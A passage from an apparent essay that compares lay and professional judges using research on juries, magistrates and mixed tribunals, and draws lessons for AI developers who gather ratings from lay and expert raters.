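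MacCoun proposes measuring judges and lay people against an independent standard. Researchers can check whether a radiologist found the tumour or whether it rained when the forecaster said it would. Trials seldom allow such a check, but experimenters can give both groups the same reasoning problem, one for which a theory of sound inference supplies the right answer, and score everyone against it. In 1993 MacCoun could find only two experiments that compared judges and jurors directly, but he noted that Robbennolt's review showed considerable progress since then. He also acknowledged that such tests measure only the quality of people's reasoning, not whether the public is represented or sees the result as fair.

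AI developers are better placed than courts to follow this advice, because many of the questions people ask chatbots have checkable answers. For example, a developer can test whether a program runs, or look up the well-documented dangerous interactions between common drugs. The developer could mix such questions into the ordinary workload and score both lay raters and experts on them. But raters who do well on checkable questions may do less well on the others, which are often where the developer most needs human judgment.

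Random checks by experts are also useful, though they answer a narrower question. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers pick out 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference, and human experts accept 120 of the 200. From those figures alone, the AI reviewers could have found anywhere from 13% to all of the acceptable papers. If experts read a random 192 of the other 800 papers, they could estimate how many acceptable ones the AI reviewers had missed, to within 50 either way with 95% confidence. But "acceptable" here means that an expert would accept the paper, so the check measures only how far the AI reviewers depart from the experts. It cannot detect a good paper that the experts would also have turned down.

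### When there is no single right answer

Some disagreements are about cases that have no correct answer, whereas everything so far assumes that each case has one, even if nobody knows it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health, and found little agreement among them. On the scale for how clearly the chatbot acknowledged its limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses two points out of five, including nearly all of those that a colleague gave four.

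Interviews explained the gap. The stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if it did not pose as a therapist and suggested professional help. Each applied their own standard consistently. Averaging a two from one and a four from the other gives a three, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

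Faulty instructions seem to explain part of this gap. If the scale had asked whether the chatbot said it was an AI, the two would probably have agreed almost every time. But the psychiatrists' underlying disagreement was about whether chatbots ought to say so, which the developer would still have to decide. With only three raters, the study cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists, but it does show that experts may not share a single view for lay raters to match.

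Spencer's formula produces an accuracy figure even when this happens. Suppose lay raters and experts disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user, but give the same answer on 70% of items. The formula still returns an accuracy of 82% for each group, although there are no correct answers. It visibly fails only when agreement falls below 50%, because it then requires the square root of a negative number.

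Verdicts have the same problem. A judge and jury might interpret the evidence the same way but disagree about how sure they must be to convict. The law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but does not define it as a number, so this disagreement is partly about values. Spencer's method would record it as an error by either the judge or the jury.

For AI labels, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, trace part of the trouble to how developers ask the question. A rater who thinks that either "toxic" or "not toxic" could reasonably describe a comment usually has to pick one. The developer records that choice, which may be nearly arbitrary, as a firm opinion and combines it with others into a single reference label. Developers could instead let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When Guerdan and colleagues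 compared five commercial AI models as judges of toxicity, the model that looked best by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for more than one right answer.

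## On which questions do lay people and professional judges differ?

When American judges and juries disagree about guilt, the judge is usually the one who would have convicted. Jurors may read the evidence differently, want more of it before they convict, dislike the law or pity the defendant. Verdicts alone can't separate these explanations. Ratings of the evidence help, as does research on sentences, damages and contracts, where lay people are not always more lenient.

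### How much evidence is enough?

In the trials of 2000–2001, judges and jurors separately rated the evidence for conviction from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest). The table below groups Eisenberg and colleagues' published counts into weak (1–2), middling (3–5), and strong (6–7) evidence.

| Evidence | Who rated it | Trials | Judge would convict | Jury convicted | Only judge would convict | Only jury convicted |
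|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Judge | 26 | 27% | 46% | 0 | 5 |
| Middling | Judge | 149 | 78% | 61% | 35 | 10 |
| Strong | Judge | 113 | 99% | 87% | 15 | 1 |
| Weak | Jury | 29 | 41% | 17% | 9 | 2 |
| Middling | Jury | 149 | 79% | 61% | 37 | 10 |
| Strong | Jury | 97 | 97% | 98% | 2 | 3 |

The results for weak and strong evidence depend heavily on who rated the evidence. Judges and juries both usually acquit when they themselves find the evidence weak, so the verdicts of each look sensible by their own ratings and a little erratic by the other's. In trials with middling evidence, it hardly matters whose ratings are used. Judges would have convicted in nearly four out of five of those trials, while juries convicted in three out of five.

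Both groups responded to stronger evidence in much the same way. As the judge's rating of the evidence rose from 4 to 5, the share of judges who would convict went from about 65% to over 90%, and the share of juries that convicted went from about half to nearly 80%. The gap between judges and juries remained after Eisenberg and colleagues controlled for the charge, the court and the make-up of the jury, and in nearly all the models that used the prosecutor's or defence lawyer's rating of the evidence. But it did not appear in Maricopa County.

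Juror confusion is a poor explanation for the gap. If confusion led jurors to acquit, disagreement should rise with complexity, but judge and jury agreed in 76% of the trials in which the judge rated the evidence simple and 81% of those in which the judge rated it moderately complex. Legal complexity also made little difference, with agreement at 78% in the simplest trials and 72% in the hardest. Judges rated the evidence highly complex in only 13 trials, and juries agreed with them in seven. The results are therefore useful evidence about ordinary trials, but very weak evidence about cases such as a long fraud trial.

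Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges have a lower conviction threshold, meaning that they convict on less evidence. Elementary decision theory shows where such a threshold could come from. Suppose that C is the cost of convicting an innocent person and A is the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting when

probability of guilt > C / (C + A).

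Someone who thinks a wrongful acquittal is as bad as a wrongful conviction should convict whenever the chance of guilt is above 50%. If a wrongful conviction is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%, and at Blackstone's ratio of ten to one it is about 91%. A judge and a juror who both put the chance of guilt at 85% could therefore agree on the facts but reach opposite verdicts because they weigh the two errors differently.

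But when researchers ask for a threshold, jurors give a lower one than judges. Eisenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Simon and Mahan, who asked 106 judges and 25 jurors to express "reasonable doubt" as a probability. The judges required 89% and the jurors 79%, so jurors should convict more readily. The jurors also required 77% in civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not, which suggests that they had trouble expressing legal standards as numbers. Jurors may instead have the lower threshold but find the prosecution's evidence less convincing. Kalven and Zeisel noticed the same ambiguity in the 1950s trials. Juries seemed readier than judges to believe the defendant, but a jury that demanded more proof would have looked much the same.

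Civil cases give some support to the threshold account. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, and that juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the injured plaintiff. If jurors were soft-hearted in general, they would have favoured injured plaintiffs more than judges did. A reluctance to convict on doubtful evidence would produce leniency only in criminal trials, which is where it appears.

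The leniency may also come from jurors deciding as a group rather than from their being lay people. A judge sitting alone has nobody to point out a weakness in the prosecution's case, while a jury has up to twelve people who might. Comparing judges with juries cannot separate these two explanations, since every jury is both a group and made up of lay people.

### Do close cases free jurors to follow their values?

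Kalven and Zeisel offered another explanation, which later writers call the liberation hypothesis. They argued that jurors seldom defy clear evidence, however sorry they feel for the defendant, but are free to let their feelings settle their doubts when the evidence is close. For example, a juror who is unsure which driver started a fight, and who thinks the likely sentence is absurd, gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt and may sincerely believe that the doubt alone decided it.

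The idea has been influential. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, counted 25 Supreme Court decisions that cite Kalven and Zeisel's research on how juries behave. But the evidence for the idea was indirect, because Kalven and Zeisel asked only the judges why the jury had disagreed with them. Based on the judges' explanations, they attributed 54% of disagreements to different views of the evidence, 40% to the jury's feelings about the law or the defendant, and the rest to unequal lawyers and facts that only the judge knew.

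Judges may not understand juries well enough to give such explanations. In the trials of 2000–2001, judges also predicted the verdict, and Farrell and Givelber found that they were right in 214 of 264 trials. But when judges expected an acquittal, they were right in only 53 of 77 trials, which casts doubt on their explanations of why juries acquit.

Farrell and Givelber used the jurors' own answers from 289 of these trials, leaving out hung juries. They built two scores from questions answered on seven-point scales. One measured how unfair jurors thought the law and the legally correct outcome were. The other measured their sympathy for the defendant and their worry about what a conviction would do to him or her. If the liberation hypothesis is right, both scores should be high when a jury acquits a defendant the judge would have convicted, especially in close cases.

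As predicted, judge and jury disagreed more often in close cases. They agreed in 59% of the trials that the jury considered close and in 91% of the others. But the jurors' feelings did not follow the predicted pattern. Juries that acquitted against the judge's view gave the law an average unfairness score of 2.80, compared with 2.22 when judge and jury both convicted, but the score was also fairly high when both acquitted (2.56) and when the jury alone convicted (2.74). Contrary to the prediction, average sympathy was lower when the jury alone acquitted (2.98) than when both convicted (3.32).

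In trials that the jurors considered close, neither score predicted an acquittal against the judge's view once Farrell and Givelber allowed for features of the case. Jurors' feeling that the law was unfair did predict such an acquittal in trials that the *judge* considered close. This only partly supports the hypothesis, which says that jurors' own uncertainty frees them to act on such feelings.

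The low sympathy scores are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they appear. Jurors filled in the questionnaire after the verdict, when those who had acquitted no longer had a conviction to worry about. Jurors may also have been unaware of their sympathy, or it may have made the case seem close, as Farrell and Givelber acknowledge. The jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted in only 49 of the 289 trials, too few to rule out a modest effect once they are divided into close and clear cases.

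The best predictor of a jury acquitting when the judge would have convicted was a clean criminal record. Juries did so in 30% of trials where the defendant had no record and about 14% of the others. Farrell and Givelber classify a clean record as evidence, and conclude that juries weigh the evidence differently from judges. But a clean record can make a defendant more likeable as well as more believable, so this result does not clearly support their conclusion. They also report Gastwirth and Sinclair's reanalysis of the 1950s data, in which judges were much more likely to think the jury sympathetic when the defendant had no record.

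Other differences look more like disagreements about evidence. When the defence called a witness other than the defendant, the jury acquitted against the judge's view in 23% of trials, about twice the rate in trials without one. In an earlier article, *Judges and Juries* (2008), Givelber and Farrell asked whether the factors that sway juries but not judges are consistent with innocence. Some defendants, according to their lawyers, turned down a plea bargain because they insisted they were innocent. Juries acquitted 44% of these defendants, though jurors would not normally have known why there was no bargain. Judges agreed with only half of those acquittals. The juries may have been picking up real signs of innocence that the judges missed, although defendants with a strong case also have more reason to insist on a trial.

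A weaker version of the liberation hypothesis is still plausible. Farrell and Givelber cite research by Devine and colleagues in which the seriousness of the charge and pretrial publicity affected verdicts only when the prosecution's evidence was weak or ambiguous. In Washington DC, judge and jury agreed in only four of 12 trials on weapons charges. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that juries may see the mandatory sentences for these offences as unfair. Twelve trials are too few to prove much, but one would expect values to matter in such cases.

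### Are lay people harsher or softer on sentences?

People who complain about the courts usually say that judges are too lenient. In a 1981 Gallup poll, 64% of people in England thought sentences were too short. This suggested that lay magistrates would be harsher than professional ones, a prediction that *Revising Images of Public Punitiveness* (Diamond, 1990) tested by comparing the two groups in London. London suited the comparison because both groups sentenced a wide range of offenders there. The professionals sat alone, and the lay magistrates sat in panels of two or three.

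Diamond used three methods. Thirty-six lay and 16 professional magistrates said in interviews how they would sentence the offenders in simulated cases. Trained observers sat in court for several months in 1981 and watched lay magistrates deal with 910 cases. Court records supplied another 855 cases of theft and burglary, of which 770 could be followed to an outcome. The methods complement each other because simulated cases give every magistrate the same facts, which real cases in different courts do not, and only real cases have consequences.

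Contrary to the prediction, lay magistrates were slightly more lenient than professionals in cases of burglary and assault, particularly when the offender had been drunk. They were not clearly less consistent either. The features of a case explained more of the variation in professionals' sentences than in lay magistrates' for theft (20% against 10%), but less for burglary (14% against 22%).

Diamond considered legal training, experience, sitting in a panel and the magistrate's position in the court as possible reasons for the difference in sentencing. The eight legally qualified lay magistrates in the interviews gave sentences between those of the other lay magistrates and those of the professionals. This may mean that legal training makes people a little harsher, but eight is a very small sample. Publicity may matter too. Newspapers named a professional magistrate who passed an unpopular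 sentence but described a lay panel only as "magistrates".

Elsewhere, lay judges are not consistently more lenient or more severe than professionals, so lay people evidently don't share a single view of punishment. Diamond cites a study of Polish mixed tribunals in which lay judges were more lenient than their professional colleagues in 70% of cases. In Hungary, there was some evidence that lay judges were more severe, perhaps because they tended to be older and more conservative.

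The polls may be misleading because they ask about offenders in general. Stalans and Diamond (1990), in *Formation and Change in Lay Evaluations of Criminal Sentencing*, found that most lay people called judges too lenient with burglars, yet preferred sentences below the legal minimum for burglary of a home. Respondents were mistaken about both the sentences and the crimes, imagining burglaries more serious than the usual ones.

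Information can correct some of this. *Public opinion towards the lay magistracy and the sentencing council guidelines* combined a representative survey of 1,004 people in England and Wales with laboratory work and focus groups. People who learned how sentencing works recommended lighter sentences and criticised real ones less. A developer who asks the public whether chatbots are too permissive may have the same problem, and would probably learn more by showing people particular answers.

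### Do juries punish companies more heavily?

In American civil cases, a defendant who has behaved very badly may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm. Critics regard these awards as the clearest example of what juries do badly, and some want judges to set them instead. Two groups of researchers tested this criticism with the same government survey of trials from 1996 and reached opposite conclusions.

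*Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, LaFountain and colleagues, 2002) examined nearly 9,000 trials in 45 large counties. After allowing for differences between the cases that juries and judges heard, it found no substantial gap in how often the two groups awarded punitive damages or in how those awards related to compensation. Jury awards were more spread out, but very few fell outside the range that a judge might have chosen. The average compensatory award was $1,047,000 from juries and $152,000 from judges, but the medians were much closer, at $45,000 and $25,000. The two groups also heard different cases, with injury claims tending to go to juries and contract disputes to judges, and plaintiffs asked juries for more.

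Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, found that juries were significantly more likely than judges to award punitive damages, and awarded more. The difference was greatest among the largest awards. They also identified 63 punitive awards of at least $100 million, 95% of them made by juries. The size of these awards was not significantly related to the compensation awarded in the same case.

The 95% figure would be more informative if we knew what share of comparable cases juries heard, because someone suing a large company for an enormous sum has a strong reason to ask for a jury. Hersch and Viscusi did account for the choice between judge and jury in their analysis of the survey, as did the opposing team, so selection alone cannot explain their disagreement.

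Small numbers make the result sensitive to technical choices. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the survey covered only a sample of trials and recorded 12 punitive awards. After weighting to represent the whole county, the judges' awards came to 67, more than judges made in all the other counties combined. *Juries, Judges, and Punitive Damages*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, later added surveys from 1992 and 2001 and again found that judges and juries awarded punitive damages in about the same ratio to compensation.

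The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Typical awards by judges and juries seem similar, and both teams found that juries' awards vary more. They disagree about how much the extreme awards matter. A company that fears one ruinous verdict will care a great deal about extreme awards, and an average could easily hide them.

### What counts as careless, or as a binding contract?

Medical negligence would be a good test of lay judgment, because jurors have to assess specialised work that they could not do themselves. But judges tried only 3% of the medical malpractice cases in the 1996 survey, so they provide almost no comparison. Physicians' reviews of the disputed care could serve as the comparison instead, but physicians belong to the profession being judged and have their own views of what is fair to expect from a colleague.

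In negligence cases generally, lay people and professional judges differ over what counts as careless. Legal textbooks often explain carelessness with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm. If a $1,000 fence would prevent a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury, the expected loss is $2,000, so leaving out the fence is negligent. Lay people put more weight on what others normally do, so they would give an owner whose neighbours all do without fences a much better defence.

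*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) brings together this finding and two others where lay views depart from legal doctrine. People think that a lie about the basic nature of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about some other important fact, even when they think the second lie would matter more to the person deceived. Consumers also tend to regard hidden fees in contracts as more enforceable than fair, whereas elite legal professionals take a less rigid view.

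In the contract research, lay people treat the small print as binding, while lawyers know ways around it. This is surprising after the research on juries, because people often picture the jury in a criminal trial tempering the law with common sense. The difference matters in practice because a customer who believes that an unfair term is enforceable may never challenge it.

Arbel repeated the three original experiments with AI language models in place of people, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced the direction of the lay answers, but they exaggerated some effects and understated others. The simulations therefore add little to what the original experiments showed about people, though they suggest that the patterns are common enough to be reflected in the text from which models learn.

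On some of these questions, lay opinion is arguably part of the right answer. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a court had to decide whether a reasonable person would have seen a serious offer in an advertisement that showed a fighter jet as a prize. The judge ruled alone that no reasonable person could have. Arbel points out that judges are rarely the audience for the messages they interpret, and this advertisement was aimed at teenagers. Legal scholars disagree about whether "reasonable" describes what people actually think or what they ought to think. If it describes what they actually think, a survey could show that the judge was wrong.

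### What legal training does not cure

Judges know more law than jurors, but they are not much better at some things the law requires, such as disregarding inadmissible evidence. Evidence rules exclude certain information even when it is relevant, for instance a private conversation between a client and a lawyer. A judge who hears a case alone often has to read the material before excluding it, and must then decide the case as though it did not exist.

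Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested whether judges can disregard information when the law requires it. They gave serving judges hypothetical cases and showed some of them such information. Privileged conversations and the sexual history of an alleged rape victim affected the judges' decisions, even when the judges had themselves ruled the material inadmissible. But the judges were able to ignore a confession that the police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer.

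In other experiments, serving judges' decisions shifted with their feelings about the people in the case, although the law expects judges to ignore such feelings. Judges may also have their own version of liberation. Farrell and Givelber cite sentencing research in which race seemed to influence judges in less serious cases but not in cases of murder, rape or robbery. Attempts to find the same pattern elsewhere have had mixed results.

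Training may help more with hindsight bias, the tendency to think an accident was foreseeable once it has happened. In one experiment, judges and citizens eligible for jury service read about a dangerous stretch of railway. Some decided whether the company should repair it. Others were told that an accident had happened and decided whether the company deserved punitive damages. The judges seemed less prone to hindsight bias than the citizens. Critics replied that participants given the two versions were answering different questions, so their answers could differ without hindsight bias.

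Juries have an advantage with inadmissible evidence because the judge keeps it from them, so they don't have to try to disregard it. German lay judges have similar protection because they do not normally see the case file. AI developers could apply the same idea by not telling expert reviewers which company's model wrote an answer.

### Facts, proof and values

The differences between lay people and judges fall into three kinds, and each calls for a different remedy. Some are disagreements about facts, such as whether a witness is telling the truth. Juries' greater responsiveness to defence witnesses probably belongs here, and so does part of the effect of a clean record. Judges' difficulty in ignoring inadmissible evidence is also factual, because the evidence changes what they believe happened. Better information can narrow these disagreements, and one side may be wrong.

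A second kind of disagreement is about how much proof to require. The gap in criminal trials with middling evidence fits this kind best, because it appears whether judges or jurors rate the evidence, and it does not appear in personal injury cases. More evidence might bring a particular judge and jury together by making the case clearer, but they would disagree again in the next doubtful case. To remove the difference, someone would have to set the threshold, which means deciding how to weigh wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals.

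Disagreements about values remain even when everyone accepts the same facts and the same standard of proof. The sentencing results mainly reflect such disagreements, as do disputes over the size of punitive damages and over whether custom or cost should define carelessness. Juries' possible resistance to mandatory sentences in Washington would be another example. Disagreements about contracts can involve both values, such as whether a hidden fee is fair, and law, such as whether a court would enforce the fee, which consumers can be mistaken about.

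A single verdict mixes all three, and so does a single label on an AI answer. Suppose a lay rater and a pharmacist disagree about whether a chatbot's advice on painkillers is acceptable. The developer could ask each how likely the advice is to cause harm, and how likely harm must be before the chatbot should refuse to answer. If the lay rater says 1% and the pharmacist 20%, they disagree about a fact, and the pharmacist is probably the better guide. If both say 5% but only one would have the chatbot refuse, they disagree about how much risk to accept, and knowing more pharmacology won't resolve that.

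## When lay and professional judges deliberate together, who persuades whom?

Most disagreements within a mixed tribunal disappear before it announces its decision, and its deliberations are secret. Rönnau's *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System* states that a German lay judge who reveals them commits a crime. Most of what researchers know about who gives way therefore comes from asking judges what usually happens.

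### How often do lay judges disagree?

In *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts*, a German counterpart to *The American Jury*, Casper and Zeisel (1972) asked presiding judges about the lay judges who sat with them. According to Hans and colleagues' summary, lay judges rarely influenced the verdict on guilt but had some influence on sentences. Langbein (1981) reports in *Mixed Court and Jury Court* that lay and professional judges diverged more in a former nine-judge court, though there was little data from it. Six of that court's judges were lay, which may have contributed to the divergence.

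Casper still concluded that German lay judges exercise independent judgment and serve a purpose similar to that of American juries. Their small effect on verdicts is compatible with this, since people can think for themselves and still agree. But agreement alone doesn't show independent judgment, and a presiding judge may never learn of a doubt that a lay judge kept quiet.

Glöckner and Landsberg later studied 67 lay judges (Schöffen), who said they would have preferred a different outcome from the professionals in 4–5% of cases. Machura, who reports this figure, adds that most of them said they had contributed to deliberations and offered dissenting opinions. By comparison, judges and juries disagree in about a quarter of trials in the United States and about 9% in Korea.

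Machura's own surveys were larger. In 1996 and 1997, 151 lay judges at the lower criminal court in Bochum and 417 in Frankfurt filled in questionnaires, and 51 of the Bochum group also gave interviews. In 2000, another 301 lay judges took part, from administrative courts, where citizens challenge decisions by public authorities. These lay judges seldom managed to uphold a different opinion against a professional on their most recent day in court, though those in the criminal courts reported success more often.

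The answers are very different when the question covers a lay judge's whole period of service. More than 70% of the lay judges in Bochum and Frankfurt, and about half of the administrative lay judges, thought that at least some cases would have ended differently without lay members.

These answers seem to contradict the 4–5%, but they count people, while the 4–5% counts cases. Suppose that lay members change the outcome in a fixed share of cases, and that one case has no bearing on the next. The chance that a lay judge has seen this happen at least once is then

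1 − (1 − share of cases changed)^(number of cases heard).

| Share of cases changed | After 10 cases | After 30 cases | After 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 4% | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99% |

If lay members changed 4% of outcomes, about 70% of lay judges would have seen at least one change after 30 cases. But 54% of the Frankfurt group were in their first year and had probably heard far fewer. For 70% to have seen a change after ten cases, lay members would have to change about 11% of outcomes. The most likely explanation is that respondents counted small changes, such as a slightly shorter sentence. They may also have counted the influence of other lay judges. People who give up their time to sit in court also have some motive to believe that their involvement matters.

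Counting open disagreements can also miss influence. Machura writes that because German tribunals usually reach agreement through discussion, many members feel afterwards that the decision is roughly what they had in mind. A lay judge who raises a doubt early may lead the professional to propose a lighter sentence than planned, and nobody would remember this as a disagreement.

Dissent is more visible in the Argentine province of Córdoba, where citizens easily outnumber the professional judges. Hans and colleagues report that over three-quarters of verdicts there are unanimous, though a sizeable minority are not. When the court splits, the citizens tend to be more lenient than the professionals. Hans and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the professionals produce the unanimity through proper or improper influence.

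### Why some members of a group count for more

German lay judges' votes count as much as the professional judge's, so the law doesn't explain why lay judges seldom prevail. *Ears of the Deaf* (Kutnjak Ivković, 2015) uses status characteristics theory to explain this. The theory is a sociological account of how hierarchies form in small groups working on a shared task. Members rarely know at the start who will be good at the task, so they guess from what they can see. Some characteristics, such as legal training, suggest a specific ability. Others, such as occupation, education, age and gender, are called diffuse because people associate them with general competence.

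A characteristic begins to matter when it bears on the task or differs between members. The group then treats it as relevant unless something shows that it isn't, so anyone who thinks, for example, that a law degree is little help in telling whether a witness is lying has to make the case. Members combine what they know about each person into an overall expectation of that person's competence, which shapes how they behave. A person who seems competent gets and takes more chances to speak. Others rate that person's suggestions more highly and are more likely to defer to them.

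Such expectations can be self-fulfilling. A lay judge who expects to add little says little, so the professional has no reason to expect more. This can happen even when nobody is rude or domineering.

Kutnjak Ivković applied the theory to Croatian criminal courts, and the findings fit it. In 1993, questionnaires went to 56 professional judges, 175 lay judges, 40 state attorneys and 102 other lawyers in two regions. Lay judges only sometimes got the opportunity to ask questions at trial, and they asked few. The professional judge usually opened the deliberation by summing up the evidence. Lay and professional judges rarely disagreed, and the lay judges rarely outvoted the professionals.

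The professional judges also thought that lay judges commented infrequently in deliberation and that their comments were not very important. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence about the comments themselves. If professionals expect little from lay judges, they will tend to underrate their comments, good or poor. To assess the comments fairly, someone would have to judge them without knowing who made them.

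According to Machura, professional judges tend to respect specialist lay judges more than other lay judges, as the theory predicts for people who bring a relevant skill. But in the labour courts, even lay judges with long experience of working life sometimes see the professional judge as the greater expert.

The theory has also guided research in Hungary. In *Empirical Research into the Relationships between Professional and Lay Judges*, Badó, Feleky and Lőrinczi (2018) expected an internal hierarchy to discourage lay judges from participating, despite their equal rights on paper. They still expected more participation than Kálmán Kulcsár's research had found in 1960, because Hungary had since become a democracy, although the relevant law had not changed. If they are right, the habits people bring to court can change lay influence without court reform.

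Machura found something similar in Germany's administrative courts. East German lay judges were more inclined to defer to authority than West German ones, and lay judges with this inclination voiced dissent less often. Life under a dictatorship may have taught the East Germans to keep quiet. Some of their caution may also have come from knowing little about the law, because the legal system was new to them and most of the professional judges applying it had come from the West after reunification.

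### What the professional judge knows and controls

Professional judges' status matters more because they also have more information than the lay judges. In German criminal courts, normally only the professional reads the file, and then uses the hearing to test a theory formed from it. Lay judges who haven't read the file find it hard to ask useful questions, and some presiding judges discourage questions anyway. Machura writes that in extreme cases the presiding judge takes an extra question as an insult, because it implies that he or she has overlooked something.

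Rönnau describes a long-running dispute in Germany over whether lay judges should see the case file. Courts long refused them access because the file mostly reflects the police investigation, and they doubted that untrained people could keep its contents separate from the evidence given at trial, though they trusted professional judges to do so. Most academics now find this patronising and argue that people with an equal vote should have equal information. Courts now let lay judges read the accusation and the main facts supporting it once the prosecution has presented the charge in court, but not the whole file.

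Rönnau thinks the remaining restriction is right. A judge who has read the file and decided that the case should go to trial already believes that a conviction is likely, and people tend to hold on to first impressions. Lay judges who read the file could be influenced in the same way, and the court would then lose the only members whose view comes entirely from the trial.

Administrative courts give some idea of what lay judges give up for this independence, because lay judges there have a right to the file. About six in ten of those in Machura's survey had read it before or during the hearing, and they were more successful when they dissented than those who had not. Access may not fully explain their success, since the more diligent or confident lay judges may also have been the ones who read the file. Still, a lay judge who can cite a specific page is plausibly harder to dismiss.

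A court therefore chooses between lay judges with a fresh view and lay judges who can better defend their view. It could try to get both by asking lay judges for a provisional opinion after they hear the evidence and only then showing them the file. AI developers could do the same with lay raters by collecting their first answers before giving them an expert's notes.

The professional also leads the deliberation and knows what courts usually do. This matters most for sentencing. A lay judge may feel that three years is too long for a burglary but not know what sentences other burglars receive. One lay judge in Machura's study said that colleagues often ask the presiding judge how courts have decided similar cases, and that the answer can control the decision. Research on Austrian courts, which Machura cites, found that professional judges may cite usual practice to persuade dissenting lay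 judges.

Citing usual practice gives the professional judge power over the lay judges, but it is also a good reason. If similar offenders normally get two years, giving this one three needs some justification. But the lay judges cannot check the professional's claim about what is normal. The professional might remember the harsher cases better, or describe a personal habit as the practice of the courts. Lay judges who have sat for several years may be able to tell the difference, because they have seen other judges at work.

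A professional judge can also warn that the appeal court will see the case differently. This can end a discussion even when the lay judges remain unconvinced, because the question becomes whether the decision will be upheld rather than whether it is right. The warning may also be correct, since the professional is better able to predict the result of an appeal, and an appeal takes time and money from both the defendant and the state.

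### How a professional can undermine a lay majority

When one professional judge sits with two lay judges, the lay judges can outvote the professional, even to convict a defendant whom the professional would acquit. In practice, they have almost no chance of prevailing unless they agree with each other from the start, according to Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*. A professional who starts in the minority has a good chance of winning over one of the lay judges, while a lay judge who starts in the minority is more likely to give way than to persuade anyone.

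Rennig's evidence is anecdotal, but simple arithmetic shows how hard the condition is to meet. If each lay judge disagrees with the professional in 4.5% of cases, independently of the other, both will disagree in about 0.2% of cases. If they always disagree in the same cases, the figure is 4.5%. The true figure is probably in between, because both lay judges hear the same evidence. Even 4.5% assumes that they want the same outcome and that neither changes their mind.

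Even when lay judges outvote the professional, the professional writes the judgment. Rönnau notes that lay judges neither draft nor sign it. An outvoted professional who wants the decision overturned can write weak reasons for it, which helps an appeal succeed. Rennig points out that this tactic works against acquittals and lenient sentences as well as convictions.

Machura collects other tactics from the German literature. Presiding judges who dislike the day's lay judges may invent a reason to postpone the case. During the deliberation they may misstate the voting rules. Afterwards they can let the losing side know that they disagreed, or hint at it in open court by announcing that the tribunal has "nevertheless" reached its decision. Some have put obvious mistakes into the written judgment so that a higher court would have to quash it.

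These reports show that outvoted judges can behave this way, and Rennig called for research into how many do and why. The practice may be rare simply because professional judges are rarely outvoted. Even so, it could influence deliberations, because lay judges who know that a professional who disagrees with them will write the reasons may settle for a compromise that the professional is willing to defend.

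A professional judge cannot cancel a decision by the lay majority, even if the lay judges have convicted someone who is obviously innocent. An appeal may then be the only remedy, and the outvoted judge could help it by describing the weak evidence honestly in the written judgment. But the same freedom in writing the judgment lets a judge sabotage a sound acquittal. Machura mentions two proposals that would make sabotage harder. The lay judges could sign the final text, or the court could write down its main reasons straight after the deliberation and have the lay judges sign those.

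An AI developer that collects lay ratings and then writes the only summary of them has a similar power. If the summary stresses the raters' mistakes, a reader may dismiss a majority that had good reasons. The developer could guard against this with little effort by asking a few of the raters to approve the summary's account of their reasons.

### When the important decision comes before the trial

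Lay judges can influence a deliberation only if there is still something to decide. German courts now settle many cases through confession bargaining. *The Turn to Confession Bargaining in German Criminal Procedure* describes how the defence lawyer negotiates with the trial judge, and the defendant confesses in exchange for a milder sentence than a contested trial would bring. It also notes the tension between this practice and the historic principles of German procedure.

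Lay judges are entitled to reject a deal, and the professional judge is supposed to explain it to them in light of the evidence. Critics complain that professionals push lay judges into accepting deals they had no part in making. It takes some confidence to reject an agreement that the judge, the prosecutor and the defence have all accepted, particularly for someone who has not read the file. Deals also fix the sentencing range, and Casper and Zeisel found that lay judges had the most influence on sentencing.

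*Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess* (2023) reports an online survey of almost 9,000 lay judges from every German state. The survey confirmed earlier findings that illegal deals remain widespread. It also found that lay judges rarely influence outcomes as much as they should, and that courts often reduce them to "mere extras". Even so, a clear majority considered their office important, and most were satisfied with their work.

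The sample is large, at roughly one in seven of the 60,000 or so lay judges in the criminal courts. But lay judges with a grievance may have been more likely to answer an online questionnaire, and they may not always be able to tell whether a deal was legal. The results are strong evidence that many lay judges feel excluded from deals, but weaker evidence of how often deals break the law.

Machura found the same level of satisfaction, with about 80% of lay judges in both studies very or quite satisfied with their role, even though they had so little influence. In Frankfurt, lay judges with a high "power distance orientation", meaning a readiness to accept what people in authority say, were more satisfied but took part less often in deliberations. Satisfied lay judges may therefore be people who never expected to have much say, and a court that used satisfaction to measure participation could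 miss a lack of it.

### What helps a dissenting lay judge?

Machura used the survey of administrative courts to work out which lay judges got a dissenting opinion accepted. Younger lay judges did better than older ones, but length of service, gender and formal education made no difference.

This fits poorly with status characteristics theory, under which education and age should bring influence. Perhaps the gap in legal training between lay and professional judges is so large that smaller differences among lay judges hardly matter. Lay judges also tend to be well educated, which makes any effect of education harder to detect in a survey. The result for length of service weakens the hope that lay judges will become more influential with practice.

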